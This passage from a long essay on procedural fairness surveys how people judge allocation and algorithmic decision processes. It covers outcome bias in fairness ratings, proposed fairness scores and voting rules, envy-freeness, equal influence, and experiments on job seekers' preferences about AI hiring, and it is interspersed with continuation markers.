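Failing lowered the fairness rating more than two and a half times as much as evidence of bias did. The four facts about how the algorithm was developed and used, such as whether staff reviewed its decisions and whether the company published details of how it worked, together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Wang and colleagues warn anyone who uses feedback to judge an algorithm's fairness to allow for this bias towards favourable outcomes.

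Some of the effect may have been reasonable, however. Most participants expected to pass, and someone who believes she is qualified has some reason to think an algorithm that fails her makes mistakes. One of the six questions in the fairness scale was whether the process would make mistakes. But ratings also fell among participants who had expected to fail, and they had much less reason to be surprised.

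Later experiments found much the same. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, asked 929 German adults to imagine an AI system allocating work tasks, working hours, allotment gardens and nursery places. Each participant got what they wanted in two of the four cases, which the experimenters chose at random. When participants got what they wanted, they rated the result as fairer and the procedure more highly. Explaining how the system decided, whether briefly or at length in technical terms, made no overall difference.

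The university experiment by Esch and colleagues involved real course topics, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes because students rated how favourable their topic was only after the allocation. Those who thought the allocation fair may have talked themselves into liking their topic. Lecturers also assured some students that the process was fair, but this had no effect on how fair those students thought it was. An office therefore probably can't manipulate applicants' judgments just by announcing that its process is fair.

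None of these experiments gave the process much chance to matter. Participants read a few sentences about an algorithm or entered their preferences in an online tool, and nobody listened to them or dismissed them. The experiments show that people rely on the result when they have little else to judge by. Fox cites a 1996 study by Joseph Daly and Thomas Tripp, which similarly found that people in organisations tended to judge fairness by the outcome when they couldn't see how decisions were made.

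Judging a process by its result can be sensible. If an office claims to allocate flats by need, and an applicant who sleeps in his car loses to a man with a spare bedroom, the result is evidence that something went wrong. But losing a coin toss is no evidence that the toss was unfair. How far to discount a loser's complaint therefore depends partly on how likely he would have been to lose if the process had worked properly.

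An office can also correct for self-interest without discarding any complaints, by comparing the ratings of people who lost only with those of other people who lost. The average ratings below are invented and are out of 7.

| | Winners | Losers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public coin toss | 6 | 4 |
| Official's whim | 5 | 2 |

Losers give lower ratings than winners under both processes, perhaps only because they are disappointed. But losers rate a decision made on a whim 2 points below a coin toss, and disappointment can't explain that gap, because losers under both processes lost the same thing. Winners also consider the coin toss the better process. Offices that discount losers' complaints have as much reason to discount winners' praise.

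### Before and after the result

Asking people to judge a process before they know the result could keep the result from distorting their judgment, but *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution* (Tyler, Huo and Lind, 1999) gives a reason for caution. Its four studies compared what predicted people's choices before they had been through a procedure with what predicted their reactions afterwards. The numbers give the strength of each link in standard deviations.

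| Who took part | Before: gain | Before: treatment | After: gain | After: treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students in the US, Hong Kong and Germany | .54 | .17 | .27 | .30 |
| Students in the US and Japan | .47 | .16 | .18 | .50 |
| Injured Americans who considered claiming compensation | .12 | .05 | −.06 | .54 |
| Chicago employees who considered suing their employer | .51 and .64 | .03 and .04 | .17 | .40 |

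Before the result, people were guided mainly by what they expected to get. Afterwards, how others had treated them mattered as much or more. So asking people before the result doesn't remove self-interest, because they still think about which procedure would help them win. For example, an applicant who has waited nine years for a flat already has reason to prefer a waiting list to a lottery.

The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. The students and employees answered the first set of questions about imaginary disputes and the second set about real ones. The injured people had real claims at both stages, but they reported their early expectations from memory, and the difference between their two links beforehand was not statistically significant. The studies also mostly measured whether people would use a procedure, use it again or feel satisfied with it, which isn't quite the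 same as whether they thought it was fair.

Tyler and colleagues think the earlier judgment is the mistaken one, because people overestimate how selfish they are, choose the process they expect to bring them the most money, and then discover that disrespect matters more to them. This would explain why people in a dispute are often reluctant to try mediation but tend to rate it highly afterwards. Tyler and colleagues see this as support for making mediation compulsory.

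MacCoun is less sure, since people who can no longer change a result may persuade themselves that they care about other things. The first study provides some evidence against this. People's feelings about how they had handled their dispute were negative on average, whichever method they had used, which suggests that they had not managed to make the best of things.

Before the result, an applicant for a flat can judge whether need or waiting time should decide who gets it, but he can only guess whether the official will listen to him. Afterwards he knows how she behaved, but he also knows whether he got the flat, which may sway his judgment. His earlier judgment is therefore more useful for assessing the rule, and his later one for assessing the official's conduct.

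### Wanting other people treated worse

Suppose 90 local people and 10 newcomers apply for flats. Each newcomer values a hearing at 8 points of well-being, and each local gets 1 point from knowing that newcomers don't get one. If the office adds up the points, refusing the newcomers a hearing wins by 90 to 80, although the locals gain only the satisfaction of seeing others excluded.

There is some evidence that people have preferences of this kind. MacCoun reports that people don't always apply their standards of fair procedure to outsiders. MacCoun also cites a 1999 study by Larry Heuer and colleagues, which found that whether people consider respectful treatment fair depends partly on whether they think the recipient deserves it. This isn't always prejudice, since someone may think that a man who threatened an official no longer deserves a friendly chat. But a person who thinks newcomers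 as a group deserve less respect will see nothing unfair in an office that treats them rudely.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to exclude such preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, about what people have themselves, from external preferences, about what others have. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people count twice. If non-swimmers vote for a swimming pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own. When an external preference is hostile, its target counts for less than one person, for example if the locals' opinion of newcomers outweighs the newcomers' wish to be heard.

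The economist John Harsanyi drew a narrower line in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He would exclude only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, prejudiced people remain members of the moral community, but without the hostile part of their personality. Their other interests still count, but a morality based on goodwill towards everyone can't also serve their ill will. The locals' own wish for a hearing would therefore count as much as a newcomer's.

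It is hard to tell malice from principle by asking people about their motives. A more practical test is to ask a local whether she would accept the same rule if she moved to another town and became the newcomer. If she would, she may have a principle, such as giving priority to long-term residents; otherwise she is asking for an advantage. The test can fail because a fanatic may sincerely say that he would deserve the same treatment in the other person's place, as R. M. Hare conceded in *Freedom and Reason* (1963).

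### Three filters

Harsanyi's essay contains versions of three filters that an office could apply to applicants' opinions. The office could ask what applicants would think if they were fully informed, what they would think if they didn't know their own position, and what they want for themselves rather than for other people. Each filter removes something the office should disregard, but also something it should keep.

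| Filter | Rightly removes | Wrongly removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | Satisfaction with a sham hearing | The wish for a public toss, among applicants who can't tell whether the official is honest |
| Judging before one knows one's own result | A loser's complaint about a fair toss | A complaint that the official mocked the applicant during his hearing |
| Excluding preferences about other people's share | A local's wish that newcomers get no hearing | A winner's complaint that the official never opened the loser's file |

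Full information has to mean information about how the process works, not about who wins. An applicant who knew who was going to get the flat could be swayed by the self-interest that the second filter is meant to remove.

Counting only the preferences that fully informed people would have removes too much. People want open procedures largely because they lack information. If an official always tosses a coin honestly behind a closed door, a fully informed applicant would know this and see no point in watching. Real applicants can't know it, so they reasonably want to watch. The office should correct their factual mistakes but accept their uncertainty, unless it can give them evidence that would settle it.

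Asking people to judge a process in advance, before they know the result, removes the complaints of those who object only because they lost. But it also excludes what people learn by going through the process, such as that the official laughed at them or that the form had no box for people who sleep in their cars. And it doesn't remove the bias of someone who has waited nine years and already knows what would suit him.

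Harsanyi dealt with that bias by asking people to imagine an equal chance of being anyone affected. But this can let many small gains outweigh one person's serious complaint. Suppose a rule requires 100 applicants to speak in person instead of writing. Ninety-nine of them would each gain 1 point, but the other has a severe stammer and would lose 50. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would expect to gain 0.49 points (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50) and would vote for the rule. The applicant with the stammer still has a strong objection to it, while the other 99 each have only a mild preference for it.

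Excluding preferences about other people's share is the crudest of the three filters. It removes the locals' hostility to newcomers, but it also removes the wish that the office treat everyone alike, since that is a preference about other people too. It would even discard a winner's complaint about how the office treated the loser, which is some of the best evidence available because she has nothing to gain from it. The filter was meant for adding up people's welfare, and it works badly for judging whether a process is fair, because fairness is partly about how other people are treated. Harsanyi's narrower filter, which excludes only ill will, is much safer.

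The office shouldn't apply any of these filters without oversight, since it benefits whenever it discounts a complaint. An outside body could require the office to show a specific error, such as a false belief about the coin, before it sets aside an applicant's opinion.

None of the filters deals well with low expectations. The applicant whom officials have ignored for ten years may know exactly how the office works, may not yet know his result, and may want nothing at anyone else's expense. He can still say sincerely that it's fine if nobody listens to him. To discount that verdict, the office needs a view of what it owes him that doesn't come from his preferences. Nussbaum defended a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, whatever they have learned to live without. Solum's argument that people must have a chance to take part before a decision can bind them would serve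 the same purpose, because it applies whether or not the applicant still expects anyone to listen.

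## How can differing judgments be combined into one measure of a fair process?

If nine applicants accept a way of allocating flats and one rejects it, somebody has to decide how much that one objection should count. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to turn such disagreements into a score. One counts the people who accept every piece of information a process uses, and another checks whether anyone would rather have someone else's treatment. A 2026 proposal measures whether everyone has equal influence over the decision. Each can expose problems, but all of them would give a perfect score to both the coin toss and the official's whim.

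### How far people disagree

People who know the same facts can still disagree about what is fair. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant heard that one of two real workers had received a $6 bonus and the other nothing, and could leave the money alone or share it between them. Some learned that the winner had done better work, and others that the winner had been lucky. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports the inequality that participants left on a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (one worker gets everything). The average was 0.68 when the winner had done better work and 0.37 when the winner had been lucky.

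People in different countries disagreed mostly about inequality caused by luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians usually shared out money won by luck, while people in China did so much less often. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans and Norwegians judged fairness differently even in identical situations, when they knew exactly where the inequality came from and what reducing it would cost. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that, within countries, richer people are more likely to think rewards should follow performance.

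These experiments were about who should get what. Participants decided whether to let the result of the random draw stand, but they didn't rate the draw itself. A housing office needs to know something similar before it holds a lottery: whether people will accept the result. Fehr and Wu add that people may apply different ideals in different institutions, so opinions about bonuses may not apply to flats.

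Disagreements about what information a process should use may be easier to resolve. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants judged whether each of ten kinds of information was fair to use in bail decisions. Here are some of the answers from the 196 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk. The rest were neutral.

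| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Participants also rated each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable or private, and whether it could cause someone to breach bail. They disagreed most about causes, but a single formula predicted 87 to 88% of the fairness judgments from each person's eight ratings. Always guessing "fair" would have matched only 57% of the Mechanical Turk workers' judgments, even with neutral answers counted as fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly reason alike but start from different beliefs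 about the facts. If so, better evidence about what causes reoffending could settle many of their disagreements.

That is probably too optimistic. Relevance predicted the verdicts best, but someone may call a man's friends irrelevant because they think it wrong to hold his friends against him. Two other studies tested the idea more directly by asking people to assume a particular fact. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) found that 26% of 100 crowd workers thought it fair to use a defendant's gender to predict reoffending. When the workers assumed that gender would make the prediction more accurate, 55% thought it fair, which left the group more evenly divided.

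In a follow-up, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked people to assume that a piece of information would cause more false predictions of reoffending for one group, such as African Americans. This lowered very liberal participants' ratings much more than very conservative participants' ratings. Both were asked to make the same assumption, so they probably disagreed at least partly about how much it mattered.

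### Counting the people who accept every input

The 2016 study also proposed scoring a process by the share of people who think it fair to use every one of its inputs, meaning the pieces of information the process uses. Suppose ten people judge three inputs that a housing office might use to rank applicants.

| People | Current housing | Years on the waiting list | Past rent arrears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
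| 3 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 4 | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| 2 | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| 1 | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |

A rule that uses all three inputs scores 0.3, because only three people accept all of them. Removing rent arrears from the rule raises the score to 0.7. A rule that uses only current housing scores 0.9.

In symbols, U is the set of people asked, F is the set of inputs the rule uses, and U_f is the set of people who accept input f:

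score(F) = |⋂ U_f over every f in F| ÷ |U|

The symbol ⋂ picks out the people who are in every one of the sets, and the vertical bars count them.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues applied this to the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, using nine inputs. They trained a simple statistical model on each of the 512 possible combinations of inputs and used the crowd workers' answers to score each combination. They also calculated a version of the score that accounts for whether people would accept an input if it made the prediction more accurate.

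| Rule | Correct predictions | Basic score | Score allowing for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inputs | 55.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of prior offences only | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Most accurate rule | 68.1% | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The most accurate rule used prior offences, two counts of juvenile offences, age, gender and race. Only 21% of the workers accepted race, so no rule that used it could score above 0.21. Using prior offences alone raised the score to 0.95, but produced about 50 more wrong predictions for every 1,000 defendants. Those mistakes could keep harmless people in jail or release people who go on to reoffend. The score doesn't show whether avoiding these mistakes would justify using race.

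Adding an input can never raise the basic score, because anyone who accepts every input on the longer list also accepts every input on the shorter one. A new input tends to reduce the score less when the list is already long. In the housing example, three people reject waiting time, but adding it to a rule that already uses current housing lowers the count by only two, because one of the three had already rejected that rule. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues prove in the follow-up that both patterns hold in general. This helps a computer find good combinations without trying them all. A second dataset, on police stops in New York, has 30 inputs, which allow more than a billion combinations, so trying every one would be impractical.

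It also means that a rule with no inputs always gets a perfect score, because there is no input for anyone to object to. In Florida, such a rule makes the same prediction for every defendant. Many people would object to a court that ignored a long record of violence, but the score doesn't count objections to leaving an input out. A coin toss for the flat would also score 1, and so would the official's whim, provided she ignored everything she knew about the applicants.

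One solution is to set a minimum accuracy and find the rule with the highest fairness score, or to set a minimum score and find the most accurate rule. The follow-up tried both. This excludes useless rules, but somebody still has to choose the minimum, and that choice can abruptly change which inputs are used. When the minimum score for the Florida data fell to about 0.45, the most accurate rule dropped several widely accepted inputs and added age, which was unpopular but predicted reoffending well.

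Asking people about whole processes is more direct. That isn't practical for 512 rules, so it is useful to build the score from nine questions about separate inputs. But a housing office choosing between a lottery, a waiting list and a points system could ask about all three. If it added letting an official decide on a whim as a fourth option, applicants could reject that process without having to object to any particular input.

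In both the Florida and New York data, rules with high scores also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that this may not be true elsewhere. If a widely accepted input such as prior offences is closely related to race, people may approve of a rule that makes many more mistakes about one group than another.

### Whose opinions are in the score?

The 100 people who rated the inputs in 2016 were American Mechanical Turk workers with a record of doing online tasks reliably. The researchers didn't select them for experience of the courts. Of the 100, 84 were white and 3 were Black, while 51% of the defendants in the dataset were Black. The follow-up used 200 raters for each input, also from Mechanical Turk, and its researchers acknowledge that these raters may not be the right people to ask.

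The choice of raters could change which rule looks fairest. In 2016, 96% of white raters accepted prior offences as an input and 85% accepted the description of the current charge, compared with 88% and 93% of non-white raters. Weighting the two groups' answers by their share of the defendants, who were 34% white, would put both inputs at about 90%. But only 16 raters were non-white, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

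Raters of the same race as the defendants would still not be in the defendants' position. A defendant may know that police in his neighbourhood arrest people for things they ignore elsewhere, which would make his prior offences a less reliable guide. He also has an interest in what the court counts against him. An online worker has less reason to be biased, but also less reason to think hard about the question.

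These measures are still influential. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures of fairness. Only four concern process, and three of these are the basic score and its two variants from 2016. The fourth relies on explanations of how a system uses its inputs.

### Share, majority, veto and stake

A score such as 0.7 shows what share of people accept a process, but not whether that share is enough. An office that needs a yes-or-no answer could let the majority decide or give everyone a veto. The crowd workers' answers from 2016 can be used to work out which inputs a court could use under different rules.

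| Rule for combining answers | Inputs the court could use |
| --- | --- |
| More than half must accept the input | Prior offences, description and seriousness of the charge, three counts of juvenile offences |
| More than half must accept it if it improves accuracy | The same six, plus age and gender |
| More than two-thirds must accept it | Prior offences, description and seriousness of the charge, juvenile felonies |
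| Anyone can veto it | None |

Majority voting prevents one stubborn person from blocking everything, but it can approve a process that most people reject. In the housing example, at least six of the ten people accept each of the three inputs, so every input would pass a majority vote. Yet seven people object to something in the resulting rule. An office that wants majority support for a rule should hold a vote on the rule itself.

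A majority can also outvote the same small group every time. A veto prevents this, but it would have blocked the use of even prior offences, because 5% of the workers considered that unfair. The court would then have to decide whom to release without any information. A veto therefore gives power to whoever prefers what happens when nobody can agree, and the crowd workers weren't asked whether they thought that was fair.

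The office could also give more weight to people with more at stake. Suppose the four people who accept the first two inputs but reject rent arrears have arrears themselves, and could lose their chance of a flat. If the office counts each of their opinions three times, there are 18 votes. Support for using arrears falls from 6 out of 10 to 6 out of 18, which is no longer a majority. Support for a rule using the other two inputs rises from 70% to 83%.

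In *The Fairness Fair*, Hosseini (2024) discusses whether people judge fairness differently when they have "skin in the game", and whether measures should allow for this. The paper leaves the question open, and there is no obvious way to weight judgments by stake. Self-interest is most likely to distort the judgment of the people with most at stake. More than one group may also have a lot at stake, since a wrong prediction could keep a defendant in jail for months or lead to a neighbour being attacked. Stake is probably most useful for deciding whom the office should consult, because the office can then examine those people's reasons instead of giving their judgments more weight.

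### Would anyone rather swap?

People could also judge their own treatment by comparing it with other people's. Economists and mathematicians call a division envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Each person judges the shares by their own values, so two heirs can both be content if one prefers the piano and the other the car.

A weaker test, proportionality, requires each of n people to receive what they consider at least 1/n of the total value. Suppose three heirs divide an estate, and one values her share at 40% of the whole, her brother's at 50% and her sister's at 10%. Her share passes the test because 40% is more than a third, but she would still rather have her brother's.

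With one flat and two applicants, no allocation is envy-free, because whoever misses out would prefer to have the flat. But if a coin toss decides, each applicant has a 50% chance beforehand and no reason to swap. The same is true if an official chooses on a whim, with the same odds. Envy-freeness compares only what people get, or their chances of getting it, so it can't show that one way of producing those chances is better than another.

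In 2017 Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues adapted this idea to groups of people about whom a computer makes decisions. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) describes their two tests:

- **Preferred treatment:** each group does at least as well under its own rule as it would under another group's rule.
- **Preferred impact:** each group does at least as well under a new rule as it did under an old one.

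For example, suppose an office gives loans for rental deposits to employees and self-employed people. It could use one form for everybody and adjust the form so that the office approves the same share of each group. Or it could assess employees on their payslips and self-employed people on their tax returns. These are the shares of each group it would approve under each option.

| Method | Employees | Self-employed people |
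| --- | --- | --- |
| One form with equal approval rates | 40% | 40% |
| Payslips | 60% | 30% |
| Tax returns | 50% | 45% |

If the office uses payslips for employees and tax returns for self-employed people, it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. The approval rates are less equal than with a single form, but both groups do better, so the change passes the test of preferred impact. It also passes the test of preferred treatment, because employees would do worse with tax returns and self-employed people would do worse with payslips. Requiring equal approval rates would make both groups worse off.

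This argument is strong when the office can approve more loans overall, but it doesn't help with a fixed number of flats, because one group can gain only if another loses. Preferred treatment is also very easy to satisfy because, as *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* points out, any single rule for everybody passes automatically. The office could assess everyone on payslips and approve twice as many employees as self-employed people, and it would still pass because both groups face the same rule.

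A member of a group may also prefer a different rule from the one that suits the group as a whole. A self-employed woman who pays herself a regular salary, for example, might qualify with payslips but not with tax returns. She would prefer the employees' rule, even though the self-employed as a whole do better without it. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) adds a test called prejudice freeness, which requires that nobody regret belonging to their group once they know how the algorithm has classified them. If the office rejected her, she would regret being in the self-employed group, and the process would fail the test.

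Other researchers applied the comparison to individuals. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) proposed it as an alternative to the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, which requires measuring how similar two people are. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) kept that principle but allowed exceptions that suit the person concerned. For example, two equally qualified people might want adverts for different kinds of job, so showing them the same adverts would not serve both of them well.

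But a process may be unfair even if nobody envies anyone else. A woman who has learned to expect little may not want to swap with anyone. Hosseini also distinguishes what is "fair for me" from what is fair for all. For example, the winner of the flat envies nobody, but she may know that the official never opened the loser's file.

Hosseini describes a possible correction in which a person's envy would count only if enough others agreed that they would feel it in the same position. In the strictest version, everyone would have to agree. This filters out unreasonable complaints, but it brings back the problem of majorities and vetoes. A complaint from disabled applicants could fail because most people can't imagine being in their position.

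### Do people see formally fair divisions as fair?

In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's opinions match these formal definitions. They asked 150 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Each worker saw ten divisions, with numbers showing how much they valued each item. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate.

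Overall, people approved of envy-free divisions most often. But they approved of them more often than proportional ones only when asked about swapping. When they were asked whether a share was acceptable, there was no clear difference between the two.

The swapping result is weak evidence about fairness. In an envy-free division, no other pirate's share is worth more to the participant, so someone who only wants the most valuable treasure will keep what they have. Hosseini and colleagues found that selfishness was the main motive for swapping. The question about acceptable shares is the better test, and the answers give no clear reason to insist on envy-freeness over proportionality. However, participants received $1 whatever they chose, so they might have cared more about the difference between the two standards if the treasure had been real.

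What people knew also affected their opinions. They were more likely to accept their share when they could see what the other pirates had received, but less likely when they could also see how much the others valued the treasure. An office could therefore raise its ratings by changing what it reveals, without dividing anything differently. Two offices' ratings are comparable only if both give people the same kinds of information.

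The pirates judged finished divisions without knowing how they were made. Hosseini and colleagues also review earlier experiments on procedures, in which people who read descriptions of several procedures seemed to choose sophisticated ones over simple ones, such as letting one person divide and the other choose. But other studies found that people didn't consider the divisions produced by complex procedures fairer or more satisfying than those produced by taking turns. People may value a procedure's guarantees when choosing it but not notice them in the result.

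### Equal influence

The measures so far record what people think of a given process or how they fare under it. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, instead ask whether everyone has an equal say in the choice. They study a group that repeatedly chooses between options without knowing at first how much each option will benefit each member. The members, or agents, could be people or computer programs.

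In one definition, each of N agents controls 1/N of the probability of the decision and must put it all on their favourite option. Suppose two residents want the housing office to build a playground and a third wants benches. Each controls a third of the decision, so the office should choose the playground with probability two-thirds and the benches with probability one-third. It could do this by picking a resident at random and choosing that person's favourite option, a method called random dictatorship.

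The score measures how close a policy comes to giving each resident a third of the probability. If the office tossed a coin to choose between benches and a playground, the resident who wants benches would get her full third. The two who want the playground should have two-thirds between them, but the playground has a probability of only one-half. The score is therefore 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

Majority voting would always choose the playground and leave the third resident with no influence, while a veto might leave them with nothing. Equal influence avoids both problems. Caiata and colleagues also prove that equal influence gives each agent, on average, at least 1/N of the greatest benefit they could have had.

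Caiata and colleagues deliberately give no credit for second choices. In their example, two children share a car and both like the front seat best, then the back right, then the back left. One child always sits in the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. The first child may be fairly comfortable, but she never gets her favourite seat. They argue that a good second choice can compensate her for the loss of comfort but not for the lack of equal influence.

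This becomes hard to defend when everybody would prefer a compromise. Suppose three residents each have a different favourite project, which they value at 1, and value each other's favourites at 0. All three value a fourth project at 0.9. Under equal influence, each resident has a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, so each can expect a benefit of about 0.33. The fourth project would give everyone 0.9, but it is nobody's favourite, so choosing it would score 0. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of equal representation, and found in experiments that they were usually small. But if all three residents ask for the fourth project, refusing it hardly seems to respect their voices.

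The score also depends only on the probabilities, not on how the office produces them. If two applicants each want the one flat, equal influence gives each a 50% chance. The public coin toss scores 1, but so does an official who decides on a whim and is just as unpredictable, even though neither applicant has any influence over her.

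## How should a decision system be assessed from the standpoint of the people it judges?

A good assessment asks the people a system judges what they think, records what they do, and separately checks how the system works. It doesn't average the results into one score. Applicants can see the difference between a decision made by coin toss and one made on an official's whim, and a score that rates the two equally misses it. But applicants can't see everything, such as whether the official's software misread a form.

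### What job seekers want

Employers often use AI systems to screen job applicants, so an applicant may be rejected before anyone reads their application. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. About three-quarters said an AI system had assessed them before.

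The experimenters randomly and independently varied six features of the systems. One was the error rate, the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). The table shows how much each improvement raised the chance that job seekers chose a system.

| Improvement | Increase in the chance of choosing the system |
| --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
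| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 0.272 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection (appeal) | 0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start (opt-out) | 0.129 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 0.068 |

Offering an appeal made job seekers 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, averaged over its other features. Having a human decide mattered to them about as much as preventing 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants.

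Whether human involvement makes a decision seem fairer may depend on what the human does. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of loan decisions in which adding a human supervisor didn't make people think the process was fairer. In a 2022 study, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Job seekers may want a person to make the decision rather than just supervise a machine that makes it.

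### Is an appeal only for correcting mistakes?

People might want an appeal because it can reverse a mistake, or because they think they deserve one no matter how rarely the system makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these reasons by varying the error rate. If people want appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value an appeal more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%, because there are three times as many mistakes to correct.

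The value of an appeal changed by 0.001 between the two error rates, with a 90% interval from −0.020 to 0.022. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change as negligible if the whole interval lay within 0.05 of zero. By this standard, the changes for appeals, opt-outs, audits and explanations were all negligible.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much more an appeal should have been worth at the higher error rate. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections was worth about 0.014. Suppose job seekers expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections and wanted it for no other reason. At an error rate of 10%, the appeal would reverse the rejections of 5 qualified applicants in 100 and be worth about 0.07. At 30%, it would do so for 15 and be worth about 0.21, a difference of 0.14, which is far outside the interval. An appeal that reversed about 8% of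 wrongful rejections would fit the top of the interval, but it would be worth only 0.01 to 0.03, and job seekers valued appeals at 0.156.

If people wanted a human to correct mistakes, they should have valued having a human decide more as the error rate rose. But the value was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The fall is hard to interpret, because it was no longer statistically significant under a different statistical model.

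The experiment also included two arrangements in which a human made the final decision. In the first, the AI made suggestions. In the second, the AI screened the applications and the human chose only among those that passed. The human in the second arrangement never sees the rejected applications, so she can't correct wrongful rejections, but job seekers still valued that arrangement at 0.257, compared with 0.287 for the first. The gap didn't grow with the error rate. Unless participants overlooked the difference between the arrangements, they can't have wanted a human mainly to catch the AI's wrongful rejections.

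These results suggest that people value process partly for itself, but haste could also explain them. Participants earned £0.84 on average, at about £10 an hour, so they spent around five minutes on the whole survey. Someone comparing two lists in a hurry may add up the attractive features without considering whether an appeal matters more when the AI makes more mistakes. The value they place on an appeal would then stay the same however often the AI made mistakes, whatever their reason for wanting one.

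Wang and colleagues suggest other explanations. Job seekers may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate was lower. The descriptions didn't mention how often appeals succeeded or how long they took. A better test would tell people how many wrongful rejections appeals reverse, and vary that number.

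The experiment also can't show whether people would want an appeal against a system that made no mistakes, because every system in it made some. The choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't refuse both systems. Evidence from other studies is mixed. In a 2018 study, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. But in a 2022 study, people cared less about being able to understand an AI's decisions when the AI was more accurate, although they still cared somewhat.

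### Choosers, observers and the people judged

The people who choose a decision system may have different ideas about fairness from the people it judges. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*. They told Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would decide whom to hire to label photographs of dogs by breed. They asked 114 "selectors" which of two algorithms to use, and told 1,404 other workers that a particular algorithm had assessed them. There was actually no algorithm, and the experimenters hired people at random.

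| Information the algorithm supposedly used | Accuracy, in the version with small gaps | Accuracy, in the version with large gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance on a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Performance, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Performance, eyesight, age, and parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Selectors preferred the most accurate algorithm and tended to think it was the fairest, even though it used parents' income to choose who would label dogs. They had reason to care about accuracy, since their task was to recommend an algorithm, but it is more surprising that their judgments of fairness followed accuracy so closely.

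Workers who got the job hardly cared which of the three algorithms had chosen them. Workers who didn't get it, and who knew how accurate the algorithms were, were more satisfied with the two that used more than test performance. Workers who didn't know the accuracy rated all three about equally.

Each worker received a $1 bonus and could share it with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among rejected workers who didn't know the algorithm's accuracy, fewer shared anything if it had used their parents' occupation and income, an objection that their questionnaire answers had not shown. Getting the job raised workers' fairness ratings but made almost no difference to whether they shared the bonus, so behaviour may sometimes depend less on the outcome than ratings do.

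An average rating can also hide the people with the most reason to object. Workers with poor eyesight rated the process about one point lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than workers with neutral or good eyesight. That gap is bigger than the one between workers who got the job and those who didn't. Yet if one worker in 20 had poor eyesight, their lower ratings would reduce the overall average by only 0.05. Workers whose parents had low incomes, however, were about as satisfied as everybody else.

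In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, mostly from a university and online data science groups, about imaginary systems for detecting cancer. The participants were neither choosing a system nor subject to one. In one question, a model trained only on one racial group was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on another group was right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three possible accuracy results for a combined system: 88% for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

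Survey participants favoured equal accuracy when they had no reason to expect a difference between groups, but when the separate models differed in accuracy, they often thought it fairer for the combined system to keep the difference. A patient in the group with 78% accuracy might be less willing to accept that. The survey gave participants the kind of information a developer would have, so it is better evidence of what developers might accept than of what patients would.

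### Whom to ask, and when

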